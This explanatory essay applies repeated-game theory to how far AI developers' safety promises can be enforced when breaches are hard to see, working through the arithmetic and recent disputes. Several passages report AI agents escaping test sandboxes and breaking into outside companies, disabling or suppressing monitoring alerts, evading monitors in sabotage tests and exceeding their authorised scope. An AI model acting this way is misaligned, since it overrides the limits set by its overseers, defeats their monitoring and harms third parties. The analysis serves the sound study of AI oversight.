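# Imperfect monitoring of AI developers' safety promises: how much cooperation repeated interaction can sustain when breaches are hard to see

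## How promises can hold without a court

A safety promise is an AI developer's public statement of what it will or won't do to limit the risk from its models. Since 2023, frontier AI companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, hold them back while safeguards are missing, and publish what they find. Only some of these promises have legal backing, and no court enforces them in full. Economists study such agreements with the theory of repeated games, the part of game theory that deals with parties who meet again and again. Its central result is that a party may keep its word without outside enforcement because others would stop cooperating with it after a breach. That works only if the others can tell that a breach took place. An AI developer can skip a test that no outsider would have seen, much as a cartel member can secretly cut its price.

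### What developers promise

Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, in which companies publish the dangers they will test their models for and the precautions they will take if the results are bad. The usual building block is the if-then commitment. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, defines this as a commitment that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In the primer's example, a model could give a malicious user enough coaching to have a real chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in a form from which a determined user could not extract that help, and must store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely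 to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published one. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies promise some safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability, and eleven promise to secure their model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability that require stronger precautions. Nine give conditions for halting a release, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it.

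The promises differ in how specific they are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the next threshold, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering publicly available models and the riskier of those that only staff can use.

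Courts may still enforce some safety promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a company that ignores its own document may break the law. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate governance framework for duties of this kind and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them; Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the L.A. Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make it give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging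 Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. A judge can act only on breaches that come to light, and Bonta says the full extent of the violations he alleges is unknown because the company discloses too little.

### Why a breach can pay

Keeping these promises takes money and time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases. It had also paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman,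 later acknowledged that a pause in September had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

A breach is conduct that breaks a safety promise, whether or not anyone notices. For example, a developer might announce precautions like these and quietly leave them out. It would save the computing power they require, release sooner and keep pace with its rivals, while everyone who believed the announcement would go on treating it as careful.

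Let π be the developer's payoff per period while it keeps its promises and others trust them, and let g be the extra it gains in a period by breaking them. The payoff is zero in a period when trust is gone, so π measures only what the developer gains from being trusted. The running example uses π = 10 and g = 4, which are round numbers for easy arithmetic, not estimates of any company's accounts. A breach that gives the developer a lasting lead counts as a larger g than one that improves a single quarter.

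### The repeated game

Game theorists model the temptation with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two developers have each promised restraint, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to comply or breach. One developer's payoffs look like this, and the other's mirror them:

| | The other complies | The other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **It complies** | π = 10 | less than 0 |
| **It breaches** | π + g = 14 | 0 |

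Each developer earns more by breaching, whatever the other does. A breach earns 14 instead of 10 if the other keeps its promise, and 0 instead of a loss if the other breaches. If the two interact only once, both breach and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their promises.

Repetition changes the calculation because a breach now has later consequences. How much they matter depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 today if it arrives next period and 8.1 if it arrives in two periods. A company has a low δ if its investors are impatient or if it may not survive the year to collect later payoffs. Lengthening the period from a month to a year also lowers δ.

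Suppose that each developer follows a trigger strategy: it cooperates until a specified signal appears and then withdraws cooperation, for a time or for good. Take the harshest version, in which the signal is any breach at all and the withdrawal is permanent. Suppose also that monitoring is perfect, so that everyone sees every past action exactly. A developer that always complies earns π in every period, and the discounted total is

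π + δπ + δ²π + … = π / (1 − δ).

A developer that breaches earns π + g once. The other side sees it, cooperation ends, and every later period brings zero. Compliance is therefore the better choice when π + g is no larger than π / (1 − δ), which is to say when

**(π + g)(1 − δ) ≤ π.**

Solving the condition for patience gives δ ≥ g / (π + g). A developer faces the same future in every period, so if it has no reason to breach today, it will have none later.

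In the running example, the threshold for δ is 2/7, or about 0.29. At δ = 0.2, compliance is worth 10/0.8 = 12.5, less than the 14 from a breach, so the promise fails. At δ = 0.5, compliance is worth 20 and the promise holds. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 100, and g would have to exceed 90 for a breach to be worth more. With perfect monitoring, a moderately patient developer therefore keeps its promise by a wide margin.

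The threat to abandon cooperation for ever after a breach also has to be believable. If each developer expects the other to keep breaching, each will breach too, because complying alone earns less than zero. Breaching is also what each would choose in a single round, so neither needs any resolve to carry out the threat.

The punishment does not have to be permanent. If cooperation stops for one period and then resumes, a breach gains 4 now and loses 10δ next period, so compliance needs δ of at least 0.4. Two periods of punishment lower the threshold to about 0.31, close to the 0.29 that permanent punishment achieves. The length of the punishment also matters little under perfect monitoring because, if the threat works, nobody breaches and nobody has to carry it out. A harsh threat therefore does no harm unless it is triggered by mistake.

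This calculation belongs to a family of results called the folk theorem. The economist James Friedman proved its simplest form with discounting, using the same reversion to the single-round outcome. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a much broader version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of average payoffs that gives each of them more than the others could hold it down to by force. This always holds with two players, but with more it requires a technical condition on the range of possible payoffs. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma example, cooperation becomes possible at δ = 1/2, the value the formula above gives whenever g equals π. For patient players, permanent compliance is self-enforcing, but so are permanent mutual breach and endless mixtures of the two, so the theorem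 doesn't predict whether promises will be kept.

The argument also requires that there be no known last round. In a known last round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both breach. Expecting this, they also breach in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin give this as the classic result for a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length, but they note that anecdotes and experiments suggest cooperation does occur when there are many rounds. An AI developer that expects a particular model to settle the competition for good would treat that model's release as the last round, so the threat of losing trust would do little to deter it from breaking its promises.

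### Rivals and audiences

Discussions of safety promises often run together two different games that share this arithmetic. They differ in who does the punishing.

In the game between rivals, each developer holds back on condition that the others do. Each can break its own promise, as in the table above, and each punishes others' breaches by dropping its own restraint. Anthropic has written part of such a strategy into its policy, which since early 2026 no longer commits it to meet the strictest standards whatever others do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay its own work until it can. Without that evidence this commitment does not apply, though the company says it might pause anyway. Its stated reason is a collective action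 problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer stopped while others continued. Altman and Brockman make a related argument for common standards, so that developers who put safety first do not lose ground by doing so.

A developer that punishes a rival's breach by relaxing its own safeguards adds to the risk the promises were meant to limit, and most of that risk falls on people outside the industry. With more than two developers, the punishment also harms those that kept their promises.

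In the game of trust, one long-lived developer makes a promise, and its customers, staff, investors and governments, who have made no such promise, decide each period whether to rely on it. Together with rival developers, they make up what game theorists would call its audience, meaning everyone who can reward or punish it. Customers can take their business elsewhere, staff can resign or speak out, and investors can ask for better terms or stay away. Governments can sue, regulate or insist on inspection. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems. It did so under political pressure, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while the company itself linked the agreements to commitments it had made in an accord with the White House. Anthropic says it wants outside reviewers' judgments of its Risk Reports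 to carry significant weight with the public and its own employees, which would help its audience decide when to reward or punish it.

The condition (π + g)(1 − δ) ≤ π still applies if the audience withdraws its trust for good after a breach. This punishment falls on the developer that broke its promise, and it is credible because nobody gains by relying on a company they expect to cheat. However, the customers who can punish the developer may not be the people at risk. A customer whose coding assistant works as well as ever has little private reason to leave when the developer skips a test for biological weapons risk. Suppose that a discovered breach reduces the developer's payoff from 10 to 6 in every later period. Compliance then requires 14(1 − δ) + 6δ ≤ 10, so the threshold for δ rises from 0.29 to 0.5. A partial loss of trust can therefore still sustain a promise, but only if the developer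 is more patient.

Both calculations assume that a breach in one period is always punished in the next. In practice, developers' audiences cannot detect breaches that reliably. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it difficult even to determine whether companies have kept them. Rivals have the same difficulty, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions of its own competitor clauses apply. A study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), hints that visibility affects compliance. Companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which leave a mark on the product, and worst on the security of model weights,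 which outsiders cannot inspect. Cost could also explain that pattern. But if visibility contributes to it, the wide margin in the running example is misleading, and the condition needs reworking for audiences that see only noisy, late or partial evidence of what the developer did.

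## What outsiders can see of each kind of promise

The condition (π + g)(1 − δ) ≤ π has no term for what the audience can see because it assumes perfect monitoring. Real audiences depend on alarms, which are signals, such as an incident or a missing report, that are more likely after a breach than after compliance. Let p be the probability of an alarm in a given period if the developer complies, and q the probability if it breaches. The likelihood ratio, ℓ = q/p, measures how far an alarm should change the audience's mind. Suppose customers put the chance that a developer is breaching a promise at 10 per cent. After an alarm with ℓ = 3 they should raise it to 25 per cent, and after an alarm with ℓ = 100 to about 92 per cent. If ℓ = 1, the signal is equally likely either way and they learn nothing.

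### Five ways a breach can show

Promises in the same document can differ widely in ℓ. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Outsiders can check some of the framework's promises on the day of a release but cannot check others at all. The table below sorts promises by how a breach would become visible. It gives the Google DeepMind promise as quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The values of ℓ are rough judgements about how each alarm arises, not measurements.

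| How a breach shows | Example of a promise | Who could notice, and when | ℓ for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | OpenAI promises to report the "details of these assessments" publicly at each model launch | Anyone, on release day | Very high, perhaps 100 or more |
| Late | Google DeepMind will evaluate again if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | Users and watchdogs who compare versions, after days or months | About 1 at first, high once the evidence is out |
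| As an incident | OpenAI: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Victims, security researchers and the press, if a model escapes | Modest, perhaps 2 to 10 |
| Only inside the company | OpenAI: "Model weights are protected through encryption", monitoring and access controls | Staff at once, outsiders perhaps never | About 1, except after a known theft |
| Not at all, because the threshold is undefined | Anthropic will match its rivals' precautions if it has strong evidence that they have all contained catastrophic risk | Nobody, even with full access | No value, since p and q presuppose a fact about whether a breach occurred |

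A system card is the report on a model's tests and safeguards that a developer publishes at release. A missing card is strong evidence of a breach, because a developer that means to publish one seldom forgets. A numerical threshold can be just as easy to check. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI didn't contest the score but argued that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater in models that act on their own. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just under the threshold.

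Outsiders can check Google's promise to test again only if they know that a model has changed. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. The spokesperson later added that further tests by Google had confirmed that the launch was safe. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days. A breach of Anthropic's promise to publish regular Risk Reports also becomes visible late, but on a known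 date, because nobody can call a report missing until six months have passed.

Promises to contain a model are harder to judge because escapes depend partly on luck. A developer with good sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests models, may still have an escape, while a careless developer may go months without any. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Unless both companies had broken their promises, p must be well above zero, which keeps ℓ modest.

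A developer may neglect the security of its model weights without outsiders ever learning of a theft. Suppose outsiders learn of a theft in 1 per cent of the years in which a developer neglects its controls and in 0.1 per cent of the years in which it doesn't. Then ℓ is 10, so a reported theft is fairly strong evidence of neglect. But no theft is reported in 99 per cent of the years of neglect, and in those years outsiders have no reason to withdraw their trust.

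Even with access, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had broken a promise whose threshold nobody has defined. OpenAI says it will "mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels" but never defines which levels are acceptable. It has set no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the risks it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that reviewed an OpenAI blueprint for regulation, says that metrics for loss of control and for AI systems improving themselves do not yet exist.

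In February 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments over its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that the High rating should have triggered safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. According to Gallagher, OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that also show long-range autonomy, an ability it has no robust way to evaluate. Two commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. But under OpenAI's reading, even an inspector with access to all the company's files could not determine whether the model met the autonomy condition.

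Vague thresholds also leave a developer's own staff to judge, under commercial pressure, whether a model has crossed them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, wrote that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgments.

Defining a promise more precisely doesn't necessarily let outsiders check it. OpenAI's recent proposal for common limits on AI capabilities would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and third parties cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. A limit of this kind would therefore turn an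 undecidable promise into one that only insiders can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Several promises cover it unevenly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to internal deployment of models at the Critical level, and the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is the first such model. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover part of it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage risks from internal use, but they must publish a report on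 a particular model only when outsiders get access to it, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, illustrates how little outsiders can see of whether a developer keeps its safety promises. During training and testing, the promise is to contain the model, and a weak sandbox becomes visible to outsiders only if a model escapes it and affects something that belongs to someone else. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models under test, running with reduced safeguards, compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. If the models had compromised only OpenAI's machines, no outside victim could have raised the alarm. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*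 (2026), California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered his office's detailed questions about those incidents.

OpenAI itself then assigns the rating, which determines whether the stricter safeguards apply. Outsiders knew that Astra might be Critical because the company announced it, and they could not have identified the day the stricter duties began.

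OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before employees can use it, and an initial period of restricted use. The company also says it paused workloads that did not comply with the new safeguards until they did. Readers learn that some workloads fell short, but not how many or how long they had run. A company that had given staff access a week before the evaluation finished could have published the same account.

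Developers promise to monitor their models in everyday use. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Customers and regulators could hardly have discovered this themselves, because there is no public sign when a monitor stops working.

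A developer's report is due when it releases a model. The Astra card has a short section on internal deployment, and so does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises the later section in two sentences, saying that staff have been using the models under controls similar to those on external use. A model that never reaches customers doesn't trigger a release report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) recounts that OpenAI said in late September it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope. A less forthcoming developer could have gone on using such a model internally and published nothing about it.

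Outsiders therefore learn about internal deployment only through employees, invited evaluators, accidents or voluntary disclosures by the developer. For the rating, the staff evaluation and the monitoring, ℓ is close to 1. Rivals face the same difficulty when a company announces that it has stopped work. OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and Anthropic says it delayed the start of new training by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any safety incident, InfoCom reports. Neither company can see whether the other's computers were idle.

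OpenAI has asked for more scrutiny of this stage. In August 2026 it called for an amendment to SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. In September it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. An inspector could examine such records, but they would raise ℓ for the public only if somebody published them or reported on them.

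### The missing risk tiers

A promise to publish something at release should be the easiest kind to monitor, so a dispute over one is a useful test. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its governance framework, which rates how dangerous a model is in tiers from one to three and covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The watchdog said OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

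Nobody disputes that the tiers are missing. OpenAI rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, a danger the summer's incidents had just made prominent. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the governance framework explained how its practices align with regulatory requirements. Forlini found it unclear why the company had published a framework with tiers and then published no tiers.

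The framework's text partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes details of its assessments at launch. SB 53 also requires the release report to include the results of assessments made under the framework. But OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement, and doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for any model.

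Whether OpenAI committed a breach therefore depends on what it did before each release. If it never estimated the loss-of-control risk, it broke its promise. If it assigned tiers but left them out of the system cards, the answer depends on whether a tier counts as one of the "details" it promised. If it judged the tiers impracticable for these models, the wording of the promise may excuse it. Outsiders would see the same system card in all three cases.

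Readers cannot work out the tier for themselves either. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model "can sometimes evade our internal monitors" when testers ask it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, but the company decides whether that counts as reliable evasion.

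This changes the value of ℓ. Everyone can verify that a tier is missing, but ℓ also depends on how often a complying developer would leave it out. Suppose that a breach would always leave the tiers out, so that q = 1, and that there is an even chance that a complying OpenAI, reading its own framework loosely, would have left them out as well. Then ℓ is only 2, no better than for an ambiguous incident. Only insiders can see the assessment behind the omission, and it may be impossible to decide whether the clause about practicability applies. Loose drafting can therefore make a missing tier weak evidence of a breach, when plain wording would have made it almost conclusive.

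The dispute appears unchanged since September. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card lists several revisions up to 29 September, none of which added tiers. In November OpenAI again gave Preparedness ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biological and chemical capabilities and, for the first time in a model it has released, High in self-improvement. According to the L.A. Times, California's suit concerns testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, not missing tiers.

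### What compliance studies can score

Most of the available numbers describe what developers promise rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Because the scores don't measure compliance, a developer that promised a great deal and ignored it would score well. The low scores still matter for monitoring because the researchers found many elements missing or under-specified. Where a promise is missing, there is nothing to breach, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether an under-specified promise has been kept. Like these scores, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records which promises exist.

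The study of earlier voluntary commitments comes closer to measuring what companies do. Companies in that study did worst on the security of model weights, but even there, outsiders cannot easily tell a company that neglects its weights from one that protects them and says little about it.

The Midas Project looks for individual breaches by comparing a company's framework with what the company publishes at release, and may then ask the company to explain any difference. This method produced the cases of Grok Code Fast 1, Deep Think, GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing tiers. It works for promises whose breaches become visible immediately or soon after, and it can expose a vague threshold when a company relies on one in its defence. It cannot detect breaches of promises about weight security or the internal evaluation of models unknown to outsiders, so the absence of such cases from its list is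 no evidence that companies keep those promises.

A list of cases cannot show how often a developer keeps its promises. That would require counting every promise that fell due, including the uneventful ones, and judging whether each was kept. The Midas Project is also an advocacy group that chooses which cases to publish, although the companies' replies mostly dispute what a promise means rather than the facts.

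When a company openly withdraws a promise, its audience can respond at once, unlike with a secret breach. Gallagher nevertheless counts Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause among the failures of the system. Gallagher also reports that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53, and thinks an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with it because it is designed to be easy to pass. A developer can therefore get a perfect compliance score because it promised little.

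Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that external assessments of compliance remain limited. Legal powers have not yet given outsiders a full view either. The Vanguard USA reports that, in its complaint against OpenAI, California says the company answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications that described selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and has published a detailed technical report and an independent one.

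## Why noise makes cooperation costly

Under perfect monitoring, an audience never has to carry out a threat that deters breaches. An audience that relies on alarms must sometimes punish developers even when its threat works, because careful developers set off alarms too, and the audience can't ignore those alarms without also ignoring the ones that careless developers set off. Economists first worked out the losses from such punishment by studying cartels, whose members also make promises that no court will enforce.

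### Punishment without guilt

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members agree to produce less than they would under competition, to keep the price high. Each firm chooses its output in secret, but all of them see the market price, which depends on their total output and on random changes in demand. A low price may mean that a member produced more than its share, or only that demand fell.

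The members can sustain the agreement with a trigger price. In the version Levin (2006) presents in *Repeated Games II*, they restrict output as long as the price stays above the trigger. If it falls below, every firm returns to its competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restricts output again. This price war lowers everyone's profits. If the firms are patient enough and have chosen the trigger and the length of the war well, a firm that overproduces loses more from the higher risk of a war than it gains from the extra sales.

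No firm therefore overproduces, and every firm can work this out. When the price drops below the trigger, they all know that weak demand caused it, but they have to start the price war anyway. If they excused a low price whenever they were sure nobody had cheated, they would excuse it every time, and any firm could then overproduce without risk. They can be sure nobody cheated only because a low price reliably leads to a war.

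Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, call such price wars type I errors, or false alarms. Levin explains that a lower trigger price makes a war less likely but cheating more tempting, while a longer war deters cheating better but wastes more profit. The firms therefore cannot earn full monopoly profits.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that has promised to contain its models during testing. Suppose a model escapes even though the developer took every promised precaution, and its customers are confident of this because they know how much it stands to lose. If they forgive the developer for that reason, it no longer stands to lose anything, so it can save the money it was spending on containment, and their confidence will be misplaced. To keep the developer careful, customers must sometimes withdraw trust after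 an accident that was not its fault.

This can work even if the audience doesn't suspect the developer. Customers who raise their estimate of a breach from 10 to 25 per cent after an alarm already had doubts, which the alarm strengthened. The firms in Green and Porter's model have no doubts about each other before or during a price war. The likelihood ratio still matters to them because it measures how much more often a cheating firm would set off the punishment than an honest one.

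Even customers who are certain that a developer complied have reason to leave it once others stop relying on its promise. The developer then gains nothing by keeping the promise, so customers who expect it to stop doing so are right to stay away. The same reasoning applies after a proven breach.

A false alarm harms the public as well as the developer, because nothing deters a breach while trust is gone. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its rivals' precautions could lapse this way, since the company would be released from it if its rivals were careful but could not prove it.

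### Promised futures as the only currency

Green and Porter considered one kind of punishment, a return to ordinary competition for a fixed time. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (1986), Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti looked for the best punishment in the same model. They then extended their method to a much broader class of games in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1990).

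In a repeated game, a player's incentives depend on its continuation value, which is what it can expect to earn from the next period onward, given the signals so far. This value is high for a developer that customers will keep trusting and low for one they are about to abandon. Without a court to award damages, a change in continuation value is the only reward or punishment available. Levin compares the arrangement to an employer who motivates a worker by promising rewards, except that no contract guarantees them, so they must be payoffs the players can actually reach by continuing the game.

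Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti turned this requirement into a test called self-generation. A set of payoffs passes if each payoff in it can be produced by some conduct today and a promised payoff after each possible signal. The promised payoffs must come from the same set, and no player can gain by acting otherwise. Equilibrium play can then deliver every payoff in the set, because the players can keep tomorrow's promises in the same way, by making new promises for the day after. Economists can therefore examine one period at a time instead of searching through endless strategies.

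The running example has such a set. An alarm occurs with probability 0.10 in a period when the developer complies and 0.30 when it breaches, with π = 10, g = 4 and δ = 0.9. The set contains two average payoffs per period, 8 and 0.

| The developer's position | Conduct this period | What follows if there is no alarm | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted (8)** | The developer complies and the audience relies on it | It stays trusted (8) | A 72 per cent chance that it stays trusted (8) and a 28 per cent chance that trust ends (0) |
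| **Not trusted (0)** | The developer breaches and nobody relies on it | Trust stays gone (0) | Trust stays gone (0) |

An alarm leaves a trusted developer with a continuation value of about 5.8 on average, which is 72 per cent of 8. With δ = 0.9, today's payoff makes up a tenth of the developer's average payoff and the future makes up the rest. A developer that complies therefore gets

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5.8) = 8,

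and a developer that breaches gets

0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5.8) = 8.

The developer gains nothing by breaching, and the value of being trusted is 8, which matches the table. The lower row also holds because a developer that nobody relies on earns nothing whatever it does.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, calls this kind of rule a "tolerant grim trigger" and notes that players can get the same effect without a lottery by withdrawing cooperation for a limited time after every bad signal. In the example, if the audience stays away for three periods after each alarm, that is slightly too few to deter a breach, and four periods reduce the developer's average payoff from 8 to about 7.6.

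The table contains only the best and worst payoffs, a pattern economists call the bang-bang property. Abreu and colleagues found that the cartel needs only two levels of output and two sets of prices to do as well as possible. One set of prices keeps the firms in the cooperative phase, and the other keeps them in the price war. The 1990 paper adds that, under certain conditions, efficient equilibria must have this property, meaning that after every history the players go on to one of the extreme points of the set of possible payoffs.

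Deterring breaches means sometimes punishing a developer that kept its promise. An audience gets the most deterrence for each such false alarm by punishing the signals that point most strongly to a breach, so it should punish those as severely as it can before it punishes weaker ones. An economist's blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), quotes David Pearce's 1992 explanation that players generally lose efficiency if they punish a wider range of signals more mildly, because the wider range is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

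### The price of a false alarm

Abreu, Pearce and Paul Milgrom gave a formula for the loss in a 1991 paper on repeated partnerships. The formula follows from the developer's own calculation. Let V be the total discounted value of being trusted at the start of a period, and let L be the average amount of that value the developer loses after an alarm. L cannot be larger than V, because the developer has no more trust to lose.

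A developer that complies earns π today. In the next period it is still worth V, less the loss L if an alarm occurred, which has probability p:

V = π + δ(V − pL).

A developer that breaches earns g more today but faces the loss with probability q:

π + g + δ(V − qL).

Compliance is the better choice if the extra expected punishment is at least as large as the gain:

g ≤ δ(q − p)L.

The audience should make L no larger than this requires, because a developer that complies also pays L whenever it is unlucky. The cheapest punishment that works therefore has δL = g/(q − p). Putting this into the first equation gives

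V = π + δV − pg/(q − p).

Now move δV to the left and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by p. The left side, (1 − δ)V, is the developer's average payoff per period:

**best average payoff = π − g/(ℓ − 1).**

Without noise the developer would earn π, so false alarms reduce its expected payoff by g/(ℓ − 1). With ℓ = 3, a careful developer expects to lose 2 per period to punishment and a careless one expects to lose 6, and the difference of 4 cancels the gain from the breach. With ℓ = 1.5, these expected losses must rise to 8 and 12 to keep the same difference.

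If ℓ is no higher than 1 + g/π, false alarms destroy at least as much value as trust creates, and there can be no cooperation. In the running example that limit is 1.4. The discount factor does not appear in the formula for this limit, so greater patience cannot sustain cooperation when alarms are too uninformative. Wolitzky explains that a more patient player needs a smaller risk of punishment to stay honest but loses more from each punishment, and the two effects cancel. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 in the example, the audience can cut the share of alarms after which it leaves for good from 28 per cent to 2.5 per cent. But when it does leave, the developer loses trust worth 800 in total instead of 80.

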